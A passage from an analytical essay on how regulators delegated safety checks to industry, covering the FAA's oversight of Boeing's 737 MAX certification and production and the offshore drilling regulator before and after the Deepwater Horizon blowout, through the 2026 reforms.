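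Similar complaints continued after the crashes. Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reports that 35% of participating Boeing employees raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence in an FAA survey between May and July 2021. CBS News describes those who complained as a small group. One of them had to explain to a manager why they couldn't approve something, and said the company then looked for another employee who would. Because the surveys differed, the fall from 39% to 35% does not show an improvement.

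Reports of pressure also don't establish that anyone approved something they believed to be unsafe. They don't show that Boeing was unusual either, since there are no comparable figures for other manufacturers. Richard Kucera, a former engineer at GE Aviation, gave Senate Commerce Committee staff a similar account, saying he had to prepare engines to pass conformity tests and also conduct those tests for the FAA.

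In the draft of a 2020 survey, 54% of the FAA's certification staff said that the agency's delegation was not appropriate. They answered after the crashes, when criticism of the programme was widespread, so hindsight may have raised the figure. But they also knew best what the agency could check.

A representative might also keep quiet for reasons other than pressure. In a letter to the FAA, Senator Charles Grassley drew on an investigation which found that Boeing's representatives had sometimes raised concerns inside the company but not with the agency. Since no rule required them to pass on everything they learned, an employee who reported a hazard to a manager might reasonably have believed that this was enough. Such an employee could fail to tell the agency without the self-interest that keeps Aghion and Tirole's delegate silent.

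### Capture or compliance?

The Democratic House staff saw regulatory capture in this record. In *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, published by AJOT, two senior Republicans on the same committee instead read the inspector general's 2020 timeline as evidence that the FAA had followed its process but had relied on assumptions that it and Boeing needed to re-examine.

The disagreement was not purely partisan. Senate Commerce Committee staff working for a Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, heard from 57 whistleblowers and concluded that FAA managers often favoured the companies they regulated. Their investigation mostly concerned airlines and other operators, and they said that the MAX's certification was not their focus and that they could not determine how far these problems had contributed to it.

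In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general confirmed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but found that it had left the FAA with a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The agency's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models. The FAA had not implemented risk-based oversight of the Boeing unit, and the unit's structure did not ensure that its members were adequately independent. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. These findings support the view that an overseer can lose control through authorised steps.

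The Special Committee gave the strongest defence of the certification system, which it judged effective. It reported that deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. These figures reveal little about the MAX because neither of the aircraft that crashed belonged to an American airline, so all 346 deaths are excluded. The starting year, 1996, was also unusually deadly for American airlines. The committee asked a range of experts whether certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have made it safer, and they consistently said no. However, the committee described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory", and much of what it heard came from Boeing and the FAA.

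The Special Committee believed that delegation was worthwhile overall, and it may well be. A scheme can work for thousands of routine findings and still fail when a company understates the importance of a new system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took no position on whether ODA was desirable in general, but it recommended that the FAA consider making the process less cumbersome, because bureaucracy could stifle the communication the agency needed. Adding formal steps would therefore not necessarily have helped.

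Carpenter and Moss's strict test of capture requires intent, and there is evidence that industry strategically pushed for more delegation. According to Senate Commerce Committee staff, the FAA set up an industry advisory group in 2012 that promoted delegation, and in 2015 the agency and industry adopted plans and metrics that prioritized efficiency. The test also requires that the policy went against the public interest, which is harder to show because Congress had approved delegation and travellers also benefit when safer aircraft enter service sooner.

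It is more troubling that the FAA sometimes had the expertise and didn't use it. Grassley refers to several career officials who documented managers overruling the agency's experts at Boeing's request. Senate Commerce Committee staff describe an FAA engineer who warned that the lithium-ion battery on another Boeing airliner, the 787, could cause a catastrophic fire if it had no fireproof enclosure. After battery fires led the FAA to ground the 787, the agency required a steel containment box, as the engineer had first proposed.

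### The conspiracy charge

In January 2021 the Justice Department accused Boeing of conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides what training pilots need. This charge is the fact that fits worst with an account of control passing without a conspirator. In an agreement that deferred prosecution, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the group about MCAS. The pilots had learned that MCAS could operate at low speeds, but they let the group go on believing that it operated only at high speeds. The group then left MCAS out of its report on pilot training. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines.

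Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short. Southwest Airlines, an important early customer, wanted its existing 737 pilots to fly the MAX without simulator training. The Columbian reports that Boeing, through its chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, had every mention of MCAS removed from the flight manual to avoid scrutiny that might have led to a simulator requirement.

In November 2016, after MCAS surprised him in a simulator, Forkner wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The message suggests that his earlier statements were honest mistakes, but also that he knew from then on that he needed to correct them.

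Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud in October 2021, arguing that he had hidden what he knew about MCAS from the FAA and so cheated Boeing's airline customers. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had failed to tell him about the change and that the government had made him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him on all four remaining counts. This was the only part of the matter to reach a jury. The verdict does not mean that nobody deceived the FAA, and the jury did not have to decide whether Boeing had conspired.

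In October 2022, the judge in Boeing's own case, Reed O'Connor, found that the 346 people would not have died but for Boeing's conspiracy, and ruled that their relatives counted as representatives of crime victims. In 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms of the plea. The department then agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested about $1.1 billion. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request, although he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest. Boeing has admitted the facts behind the charge but has not been convicted.

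O'Connor's 2022 finding is the best evidence that deliberate deception caused the crashes. He reasoned that the FAA would have required more training if it had known the truth, and that better-trained crews could have saved the aircraft. He reached this conclusion in a dispute over victims' rights, not after a criminal trial, but it is plausible, and any account of the MAX that treats the deception as incidental is wrong.

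### Which failures needed concealment

If the two technical pilots had told the Aircraft Evaluation Group everything they knew instead of deceiving it, the group could have required simulator training and a description of MCAS in the manual. That would have given the crews a better chance. But the group was responsible for training, not the design, so MCAS would still have relied on one sensor and repeated its commands.

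If Boeing had presented MCAS as a new function from the start, instead of deciding in 2013 to play it down, the FAA might have kept the approval for itself and questioned the hazard rating. Nobody can be sure, because the agency was already short of engineers and had other new systems to review. Ewbank also alleges that Boeing concealed flaws in the MAX's crew alerting system. Senate Commerce Committee staff, summarising his account, described the flaws as "creatively hidden or outright withheld". This is one former employee's allegation, but if it is true, the FAA was unaware of problems beyond MCAS.

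Boeing also prolonged an accidental fault by not promptly telling the FAA about it. The company intended every MAX to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. As the FAA explains, a software error meant that the warning worked only on aircraft whose airlines had chosen an optional indicator. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 but did not tell the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

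Other failures occurred without concealment. The FAA knew about the rule for amended designs, the ratio of 25 FAA staff to 1,500 Boeing representatives, and the practice of accepting safety assessments late. Its flight-test staff knew about the stronger MCAS. The standards for pilot reaction time had been in use for decades, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review questioned whether they still suited aircraft in which one fault could set off several alarms.

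The second crash is especially hard to blame on concealment during certification. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. An FAA risk calculation from the following month, which House staff later examined, predicted about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The Los Angeles Times reports that the agency did not start to review its certification of MCAS until January 2019, more than two months after the first crash. It let the aircraft keep flying until 13 March, three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. By then the FAA knew what MCAS could do and had judged, wrongly, that pilots could manage it until Boeing had a fix.

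When the FAA later reviewed Boeing's redesign, it made every finding related to MCAS itself rather than delegating any to Boeing. More than 40 of its staff spent over 60,000 hours on the work, according to the FAA. They and Boeing identified an unlikely failure of the flight control computer that had required a quick response from the pilot, and Boeing added a monitor to shut down the faulty commands. The agency was evidently able to examine the system closely once it decided to. The FAA (2026) describes similar direct work on flight controls and safety assessments for a later model, the MAX-7.

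But 60,000 hours is more than a year's work for all 25 people in the office that oversaw Boeing, and the original aircraft had 91 certification plans. The FAA could not have given each plan that much attention, so it had to choose which systems to examine closely. For MCAS, it based that choice largely on Boeing's description.

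## What investigators found about offshore drilling oversight before Deepwater Horizon

The FAA was responsible for approving MCAS but delegated that approval to Boeing. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated oil drilling in US federal waters from 1982 to 2010, often didn't require approval for critical decisions, because its rules left them to the company drilling the well.

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 of the 126 people aboard. The well then leaked an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil. The largest US offshore spill until then, from the tanker Exxon Valdez in 1989, was about 250,000 barrels, according to Carrigan in *Reform in Real Time*.

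President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill to investigate, and its lawyers published their own account of the causes in the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). Congress never gave the Commission the power to demand documents, so it depended on the companies' cooperation. The Chief Counsel's team said this did not meaningfully hinder its work, although Halliburton, the cement contractor, refused to hand over documents about its internal procedures.

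### One agency with three jobs

MMS leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and enforced the safety rules. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the Commission's view that MMS had, from its creation, "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" that conflicted with its duty to keep drilling safe.

Its safety work also became harder as companies moved into deep water. The Chief Counsel's team explains that a good shallow-water well produces a few thousand barrels of oil a day, while deepwater wells commonly produce more than 10,000. But pressure in the deep reservoirs is often very high, and gas expands as it rises, so ten barrels at a depth of 5,000 feet can become more than 1,000 at the surface. A crew that is slow to notice a leak may be unable to stop it.

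The Minerals Management Service (MMS) mostly wrote detailed rules for equipment and operations, then checked whether companies followed them. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) points out that such rules can take years to write and lag behind the technology. MMS's funding and technical staff stayed level or shrank as drilling increased.

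In July 2010 Edolphus Towns, who chaired the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (2011), told a hearing that drilling in the Gulf had grown tenfold while the number of inspectors had risen by only 13%. Fewer than 60 inspectors had to do more than 18,000 inspections a year, or over 300 each. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council put the ratio at about one inspector for every 54 facilities in the Gulf, compared with one for every five in the Pacific region.

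An earlier National Academies review had also found that MMS lacked the staff to make as many surprise visits in the Gulf as it had planned, although it gave nearly every facility its annual inspection, which it announced in advance.

More inspectors would have helped only if the rules they enforced had addressed the problems that led to the blowout. The Chief Counsel's team concluded that the regulations of the time had "little relevance" to those problems.

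### How the rules gave control to industry

MMS took many of its safety standards from industry, including the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil companies' trade association. API also lobbies for the industry, and Petroleum News reports that the Commission thought the lobbying compromised API's work on standards.

Norway also relies heavily on technical codes, which its regulator and the industry revise together. But the Norwegian regulator makes unannounced audits with its own staff and outside experts, and it withholds consent for drilling if it decides that a company lacks the necessary expertise. An agency can use the industry's standards and keep real authority, as long as it can judge how a company applies them. According to the Chief Counsel's team, MMS staff did not have the training or experience to evaluate the overall safety of a project like Macondo.

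In other cases MMS set a goal and let companies decide how to meet it. In 2000 it told them to have a backup way to activate the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that is supposed to seal a well in an emergency. Towns described leaving the method to the companies as putting them "on the honor system". Various reports had documented weaknesses in blowout preventers over the years, but the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council found that both industry and government trusted the device as a fail-safe.

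These warnings are good evidence of lax oversight, but they explain less about the deaths. By the time the crew activated the blowout preventer, oil and gas had already passed it and were rising towards the rig. The Chief Counsel's team believed the first explosions would have happened whether or not the device worked. A better device might still have reduced the spill.

MMS also exempted BP's plans for the well from a detailed environmental review. US law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, but they can exclude whole classes of activity that they consider harmless. *Regulatory Blowout*, a paper by Flournoy, Andreen and colleagues for the Center for Progressive Reform, first published in October 2010, calls MMS a "serial abuser" of these exclusions. In the environmental study it did carry out, MMS considered no spill larger than 4,600 barrels,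 about a thousandth of what Macondo released.

The decision to neglect the worst case was only partly the agency's own. In 1986 the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew a rule that had required agencies to analyse the worst case when important information was missing. Flournoy and colleagues suggest that the old rule might have prevented the disaster or at least improved the response. An improved response is more plausible than prevention, because a study of where spilled oil might go would not have involved testing the cement in the well.

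### The test that no rule required

By 20 April the crew had finished drilling and was preparing to leave the well until BP returned to produce oil. During drilling, a column of heavy fluid called mud had held back the oil and gas. The crew was about to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, after which the well would depend on the cement that BP and Halliburton had pumped to the bottom.

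A negative-pressure test checks whether such cement will hold. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well below that of the oil and gas outside and watches for anything leaking in. The Chief Counsel's team found that the test at Macondo clearly showed a leak. Some experienced workers employed by Transocean, the rig's owner, attributed the odd pressure readings to a "bladder effect". BP's two supervisors on the rig accepted this explanation, which the team considered implausible on its face. The crew went on to remove the mud and missed further signs of a leak in the hour before the explosion.

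The part of the Commission's final report reproduced in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011) says that no regulation required a negative-pressure test or described how to do one, and that there were no detailed requirements for testing the cement. BP was free to decide how to handle the negative-pressure test, but it had not trained its supervisors to carry out or interpret one, so it had given the matter little thought.

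No official had to see the result before work continued. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council thought an official who reviewed the data might have realized that the cement had failed, though an MMS official with little training could also have accepted the bladder effect as an explanation. BP had engineers in Houston and a conference room there with screens that showed data from the well in real time, but it had no policy requiring anyone to watch them. Neither the government nor BP required the crew to get a second opinion.

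MMS did have a say in BP's plan for leaving the well. BP applied for a permit on 16 April but settled the procedure only at the last minute. The Commission found that MMS had not assessed all of the risks. As with MCAS, the regulator relied on a description of something the company was still changing.

An existing training requirement took BP's regular supervisor off the Deepwater Horizon just before the critical work. MMS regulations and BP policy required supervisors to take well control training, and he left for his course. The Chief Counsel's team notes that his substitute had never held that post on the rig and did not know the well's history. BP could have asked for permission to delay the course, but did not.

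A later government investigation found evidence that the companies had broken regulations already in force. But enforcing those regulations perfectly would still have left the most important test to the people on the rig.

### Checking among the contractors

BP in turn delegated much of the work. Only a few of the people on the rig worked for BP, and most of the others worked for Transocean, Halliburton or smaller contractors.

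BP's engineers had doubts about the Halliburton engineer who designed the cement and had asked Halliburton to replace him. The Chief Counsel's team found that BP's engineers still did not review his work line by line. In February, a Halliburton laboratory test had shown that the cement mixture was unstable. BP had the results but apparently did not examine them properly.

The Halliburton engineer had warned that BP was using too few centralizers, which center the pipe in the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. A BP engineer dismissed the problem in an email, writing "who cares, it's done, end of story". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill quoted the email at the start of its chapter on the blowout.

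Halliburton had other concerns that it did not raise. Its engineer told investigators that recommending a further check of the cement was not the company's role. An employee of another contractor said, "we do what the company man requests". BP relied on the contractors' expertise and the contractors relied on BP to decide, so each had a reason to assume the other had dealt with a problem.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the delegate gains real authority because he knows the facts. On the rig, apparent expertise was enough to shift the decision, because BP's supervisors deferred to men who seemed to know what the test meant but were wrong.

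Some of the behaviour was less innocent. The Chief Counsel's team criticised Halliburton for selectively reporting test data to BP. Many of the decisions also saved the companies time and money. The Commission's chapter *Changing Business as Usual* says these decisions were made "without full appreciation of the associated risks", which is close to Rasmussen's account of drift. Oberon Houston, a former BP engineer who had worked on a North Sea platform, told the Commission that the company focused intensely on costs. "No one's ever asked to cut corners or take a risk," he said, "but it often ends up like that."

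### Gifts, jobs and friendships

MMS also had a corruption scandal, which many people understandably connected with the blowout. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported "a culture of ethical failure" in the royalty-in-kind programme, which collected some of the government's share as oil and gas instead of money. Over four years, senior employees had accepted gifts from oil company staff, had sex with them and abused drugs with them.

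The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports the political scientist Christopher Carrigan's objection that the improper behaviour occurred largely in the revenue unit. That unit had a different job and different locations from the agency's regulators. Misconduct there shows poor management at MMS, but it is weak evidence that anyone had corrupted the safety inspectors.

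The inspector general's second report, released in May 2010, is harder to dismiss because it did concern inspectors. Some had accepted gifts from oil companies, and at least one had inspected a company's operations while negotiating for a job with it. These are ordinary conflicts of interest that can be explained without a theory of drift. However, the report covered the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, while the New Orleans office oversaw Macondo. The Chief Counsel's team mentions inadequate rules and poorly trained staff in its summary of the regulatory causes, but no gifts or bribes.

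The manager of the Lake Charles office told investigators that inspectors and oil workers had often grown up together. This is better evidence for cultural capture than the experiments Kwak cites, since it concerns real inspectors and the people they inspected. It still does not show that an inspector overlooked a hazard to spare a friend.

In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, the director of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Congress that MMS largely saw itself as "a partner of industry" and had given Transocean a safety award. An impartial agency with the same information might also have given the award, though it looks terrible in hindsight.

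Darrell Issa, the senior Republican on Towns's committee, said that a father and son carried out the last MMS inspection of the Deepwater Horizon. MMS required two inspectors so that they would check each other's work, which relatives are less likely to do. But the inspection took place before the final cement job, so unrelated inspectors could not have caught the failed test either.

### Carrigan's case against capture

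Flournoy and colleagues argue that the oil industry "captured" MMS over several administrations, and that the agency came to see the industry, rather than the public, as its constituency. In *Captured by Disaster?*, a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Carrigan (2014) disagrees. He argues that MMS favoured energy production and revenue because Congress and successive presidents had set those priorities, and that oil companies benefited as a result.

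Carrigan's best evidence is his finding, summarised in The Regulatory Review, that for years before the spill congressional oversight focused on MMS as a collector of revenue and paid little critical attention to its work as a regulator. The 2010 hearing fits this account. Issa said his committee had been pursuing problems at MMS for almost six years, and his example was a contract that one official after another had initialled without reading.

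Presidents also shaped what MMS could do. John Mica, another Republican on the committee, complained that the Obama administration had proposed in February 2010 to cut $2 million from the agency's budget for environmental reviews. The next month, the administration announced plans to open more offshore areas to drilling. Mica was criticizing a Democratic administration, but Issa traced the agency's failings through the Bush and Clinton years. The slogan "drill, baby, drill" suggests that many voters also wanted more drilling.

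Carrigan also argues, less convincingly, that Congress would probably have noticed if revenue collection had been undermining safety. Legislators who paid little attention to safety were unlikely to notice, so their silence is better evidence of what they cared about than that regulation was working.

In a later book, *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan uses statistics, formal theory and a detailed study of MMS to question whether agencies with several missions are bound to regulate badly. He concludes that combining missions can sometimes be better than separating them, which challenges the Commission's claim about a built-in conflict. The Interior Department began to break up MMS within weeks of the spill, but an agency with safety as its only mission could still lack the rules, money and engineers that MMS lacked.

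The Commission partly agreed with Carrigan, in that it did not blame MMS alone. Legal Planet's *plenty of blame to go around* (2011) quotes the Commission's conclusion that attempts to strengthen oversight, tighten safety rules and pay for better regulators were "either overtly resisted or not supported" by industry, members of Congress and several administrations. The main difference from Carrigan's account is that the Commission names industry as one of the causes.

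Carrigan's defence of MMS does not rule out capture through Congress. If oil companies persuaded Congress to keep the agency weak, regulation could have served the industry even though MMS faithfully obeyed Congress. Carpenter and Moss's definition would cover this, because it concerns regulation and not only the regulator. Proving it, though, would require showing that the industry's efforts mattered appreciably, given that voters wanted cheap fuel and the Treasury wanted revenue. The Commission lists who resisted or failed to help, but does not say how much each contributed.

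I find Carrigan's account of MMS's motives persuasive, but the loss of control is still a problem, because an agency can be faithful to Congress and still be unable to tell whether a well is safe.

### What one disaster can show

The oil industry disputed how much anyone could learn from Macondo. API's Erik Milito complained that the Commission had cast doubt on an entire industry after reviewing "a single incident" (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*).

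Investigators studied the Macondo well because it blew out, but the same gaps in the rules applied to other Gulf wells that did not. The gaps therefore cannot explain why this well failed when others held, though they can explain why nobody outside the companies was in a position to stop the work once the cement had failed. One case is enough to establish that, as long as the documents and testimony are reliable, but it cannot show how often such failures occur.

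Evidence from before the explosion is especially valuable because hindsight cannot have influenced it. In March 2010, about five weeks before the explosion, reviewers hired by Transocean surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon as part of a study of four rigs and onshore staff. The Commission reports in *Changing Business as Usual* that 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But the reviewers also found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". The survey was cause for concern at the time, but it gave little reason to expect the next disaster on this rig in particular.

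According to the Commission, BP's recent safety record in the Gulf was also "reportedly excellent", but a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare accidents. BP said that its injury rates and spills worldwide had fallen by about 75% since 1999, yet during that period an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Falls and sprains are frequent enough to measure, and a company can reduce them without making an explosion less likely.

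This also weakens the Commission's most useful comparison. Petroleum News reports the Commission's finding that in recent years fatality rates on offshore rigs were four times higher in US waters than in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. The comparison covers far more than one accident and suggests that the companies alone did not account for the difference. But most fatal accidents at work are not blowouts, and the rates alone do not show how much of the difference was due to regulation. Britain and Norway had also changed their regulatory systems after disasters, including the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 workers.

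In August 2009, eight months before Macondo, the Montara well off Australia failed in a similar way. It blew out after its cement seal failed, and it leaked for about ten weeks. Halliburton had done the cementing there too, for a different operator and outside MMS's jurisdiction. The Australian inquiry considered it inappropriate to criticise Halliburton, because the operator was in charge and nobody had expected the contractor to do more than follow instructions. Montara makes it harder to dismiss Macondo as the fault of one reckless company or to treat it as a problem peculiar to one American agency.

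Records of near misses could help show how often a crew misreads a test and someone catches the mistake in time, which two blowouts cannot. The Chief Counsel's team found that Transocean had recently had a near miss that resembled Macondo but had not passed on the crucial lessons to the Deepwater Horizon's crew. MMS had produced no analysis of offshore incidents for any year after 2000.

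## What happened after the delegated powers were withdrawn

The FAA took a power back from Boeing after the MAX crashes, and the Interior Department broke up the offshore drilling regulator after the Macondo blowout. Both agencies largely undid these changes in July 2026. The years in between offer some evidence on whether an overseer can recover control, but regulators and companies changed so much at once that it is hard to attribute any result to a single reform.

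### New protection for the company's checkers

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act removed the FAA's duty to "delegate fully" to a company's ODA unit the functions listed in the unit's procedures manual, according to amendment notes in the U.S. Code. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, it also required manufacturers to set up safety management systems, which are formal company-wide procedures for finding and reducing risks. The Act required the FAA to update its guidance on how pilots interact with cockpit systems.

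Other provisions concern the people who do the checking. The FAA must approve anyone who has joined a design company's unit since January 2022. It must also assign its own specialists to advise unit members, which gives the members a regular contact at the agency. Supervisors at a maker of large aircraft face a civil penalty if they interfere with a unit member's work.

The rules on interference measurably sped up Boeing's reporting. Boeing used to take almost six months on average to tell the FAA that an employee had alleged undue pressure. After it revised its manual in June 2023, it did so within seven days, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). But Boeing still left out details that the FAA needed, and the FAA's own reviews were slow. The agency had closed only 14 of 34 cases, after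 an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been open for more than 454 days on average.

The Act also created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. It made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA announced that it accepted them all. The panel found that some Boeing employees thought the new safety management system should run alongside the company's existing safety systems without disturbing them. The inspector general found a similar separation in practice. Violations that Boeing recorded in its factories did not feed into the new system. The FAA had audited that system only once, in 2021, and had found nothing unsatisfactory.

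### Taking back the final inspection

An airworthiness certificate confirms that a newly built aircraft is safe to operate, and Boeing cannot deliver the aircraft without one. The FAA restricted the issuing of these certificates to its own staff for the 737 MAX on 26 November 2019, and for the 787 on 15 February 2022 after repeated production problems.

In August 2023, FAA officials asked to give the power back to Boeing. The official who drafted the request said that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved. The inspector general analysed that official's data and found that the average number of problems per 737 inspection had risen by 0.091 a month, or nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. Inspectors may have become more thorough, so the rise doesn't prove that Boeing's work got worse, but it doesn't support the claim of improvement. The FAA had done only three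 inspections of the 787. The agency said it had criteria for returning the power but could not produce them when the inspector general asked.

The managers who favoured returning the powers to Boeing had one good argument, that they couldn't tell whether the company's measures against undue pressure worked until its employees resumed final inspections. But they did not know that colleagues at the FAA were still investigating complaints of such pressure.

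On 5 January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could replace damaged rivets, and a photograph taken after the repair shows it closed with bolts missing in three places. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months before the accident, when only FAA employees could certify a new 737.

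Taking back the last check had not given the FAA control over what happened in the factory. The agency had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, although its policy required only 54. But inspectors chose what to audit partly based on their own experience, and they rarely visited outside the weekday first shift. The final assembly of the 737 and 787 involved more than 6,800 processes, and inspectors had no complete list of the ones they had already audited. Boeing itself disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 violations on record for those years.

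Manufacturers inspect an early example of each part to show that their process can make it correctly. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that only one of the 787's seven fuselage sections had a complete inspection of this kind, and that neither Boeing nor the FAA had noticed the gap. That section was the only one without reported manufacturing errors. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA recovered its formal authority over certificates in a day, but its chance of learning the facts depended on systems it had not built.

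### The test in alternating weeks

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. In September, the FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks, starting on 29 September. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" from the agency and Boeing over the previous eight months. It returned full authority to issue the certificates to Boeing from 20 July.

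The inspector general had recommended in 2024 that the FAA set specific and measurable criteria before returning the power. The FAA agreed and set itself a deadline of 30 September 2025, the day after the alternating weeks began. The FAA did not mention the criteria in either of its announcements.

The comparison was still a better basis for a decision than the evidence behind the 2023 request. Both sides inspected aircraft from the same production lines over the same months, so a general rise or fall in quality should have affected their findings about equally. But in its announcement, the FAA did not say how many aircraft were inspected, what the inspectors found or what it meant by "comparable".

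The number of aircraft matters because serious defects are rare. Before the 2023 request, FAA staff had averaged about 28 final inspections a month. At that pace, eight months would give each side about 110 aircraft, though the real number may have been higher. That would probably be enough to show a large difference in common faults. But if Boeing's inspectors let through a serious defect on one aircraft in 100 and the FAA's never did, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that none of Boeing's 110 aircraft had such a defect. By the 3/n rule, 110 clean aircraft are consistent with a defect rate of up to 2.7%.

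Similar findings also don't show that FAA and Boeing inspectors were equally strict. The number of faults an inspector reports depends on how many there are and what share the inspector catches. An FAA inspector who catches 60% of ten faults and a Boeing inspector who catches 50% of twelve will both report six. The FAA could have checked for such a difference by re-inspecting aircraft that Boeing had passed, but it has not said whether it did.

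Boeing also knew about the comparison and which weeks were its own. In principle, it could have held back difficult aircraft for one side or the other, though there is no evidence that it did, and the deception would be hard to keep up for eight months. A more ordinary concern is that people may check more carefully while they are on trial. FAA managers told the inspector general that unit members are most likely to face undue pressure at the final inspection, because it is the last step before delivery. Boeing had good reason to avoid applying such pressure while the FAA was deciding whether to trust it again, so the trial may reveal little about how its inspectors will work when a delivery is late and nobody is comparing results.

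Even a perfect comparison of the FAA's final inspections with Boeing's would not have revealed the kind of failure that caused the MAX crashes. A final inspection tests whether the finished aircraft conforms to its approved design. MCAS was part of that design, so an aircraft with the software exactly as Boeing designed it should have passed, whoever inspected it.

The travel blog View from the Wing argues that the comparison suggests direct FAA inspection "wouldn't add safety value". This is plausible for routine final checks, and the blog points out that the FAA itself had certified the aircraft that later lost its door plug. But if a final inspection can overlook missing bolts, as it did on that aircraft, agreement between two groups of final inspectors is weak evidence that the aircraft they inspect are sound. The blog also notes that Boeing did not gain the power to approve the designs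 of two new versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10.

The Transportation Department's inspector general is examining how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the German trade site airliners.de (*US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*).

### Splitting and rejoining the offshore regulator

The Interior Department began to dismantle MMS in May 2010. It moved revenue collection to a separate office, and by 2011 it had divided the rest of the agency in two. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management leased the seabed and reviewed environmental effects, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement enforced the safety rules. In 2023 the department reinforced the separation by making the safety bureau responsible for offshore wind farm safety, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater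 Horizon Disaster* (Schuler, 2026).

On 10 July 2026, the Interior Department merged the two bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration. Order 3451, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, argues that the bureaus duplicated leadership, computer systems and support staff. It attributes Deepwater Horizon primarily to "operational failures by companies and operators" rather than to how MMS was organised. It adds that the safety rules written since then, including those on blowout preventers and independent verification, remain in force. Revenue collection stays in its own office.

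The offshore industry supports the merger. Erik Milito, who defended the industry against the Commission's findings while at API, now leads the National Ocean Industries Association. In a statement quoted in Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*, he said that having two agencies administer the same law can lead to inconsistencies and delays.

Critics expect the merger to bring back the old conflict of interest. Taryn Kiekow Heimer of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, warned that it invites a return to "regulatory capture" (*Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that some people who investigated the regulatory system after the spill have also cautioned that the merger could weaken safety oversight.

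Keeping revenue separate removes only part of the conflict that the Commission described, because the new agency will both lease the seabed and police the drilling there. The department is right, however, that the companies made the fatal mistakes at Macondo, and Carrigan's research suggests that an agency can sometimes combine several missions well. Much depends on the new agency's internal organisation, which its director has nine months to settle, including who has authority over safety enforcement. The director also has a year to report on improvements to inspections.

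The accident record can't show whether the split made drilling safer. MMS handled both leasing and safety for 28 years before Macondo, so even 15 years without a similar blowout under two bureaus would prove little. The split also came at about the same time as new safety rules, so their effects would be hard to separate.

The Interior Department promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks" on its web page about the merger, *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*. Less than a month after the order, it proposed changing the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic to reduce what it considers unnecessary regulation (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). The department could have made the same proposal with two bureaus, so the merger didn't cause it, and keeping the bureaus apart would not have protected the rules.

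### The pressures that remained

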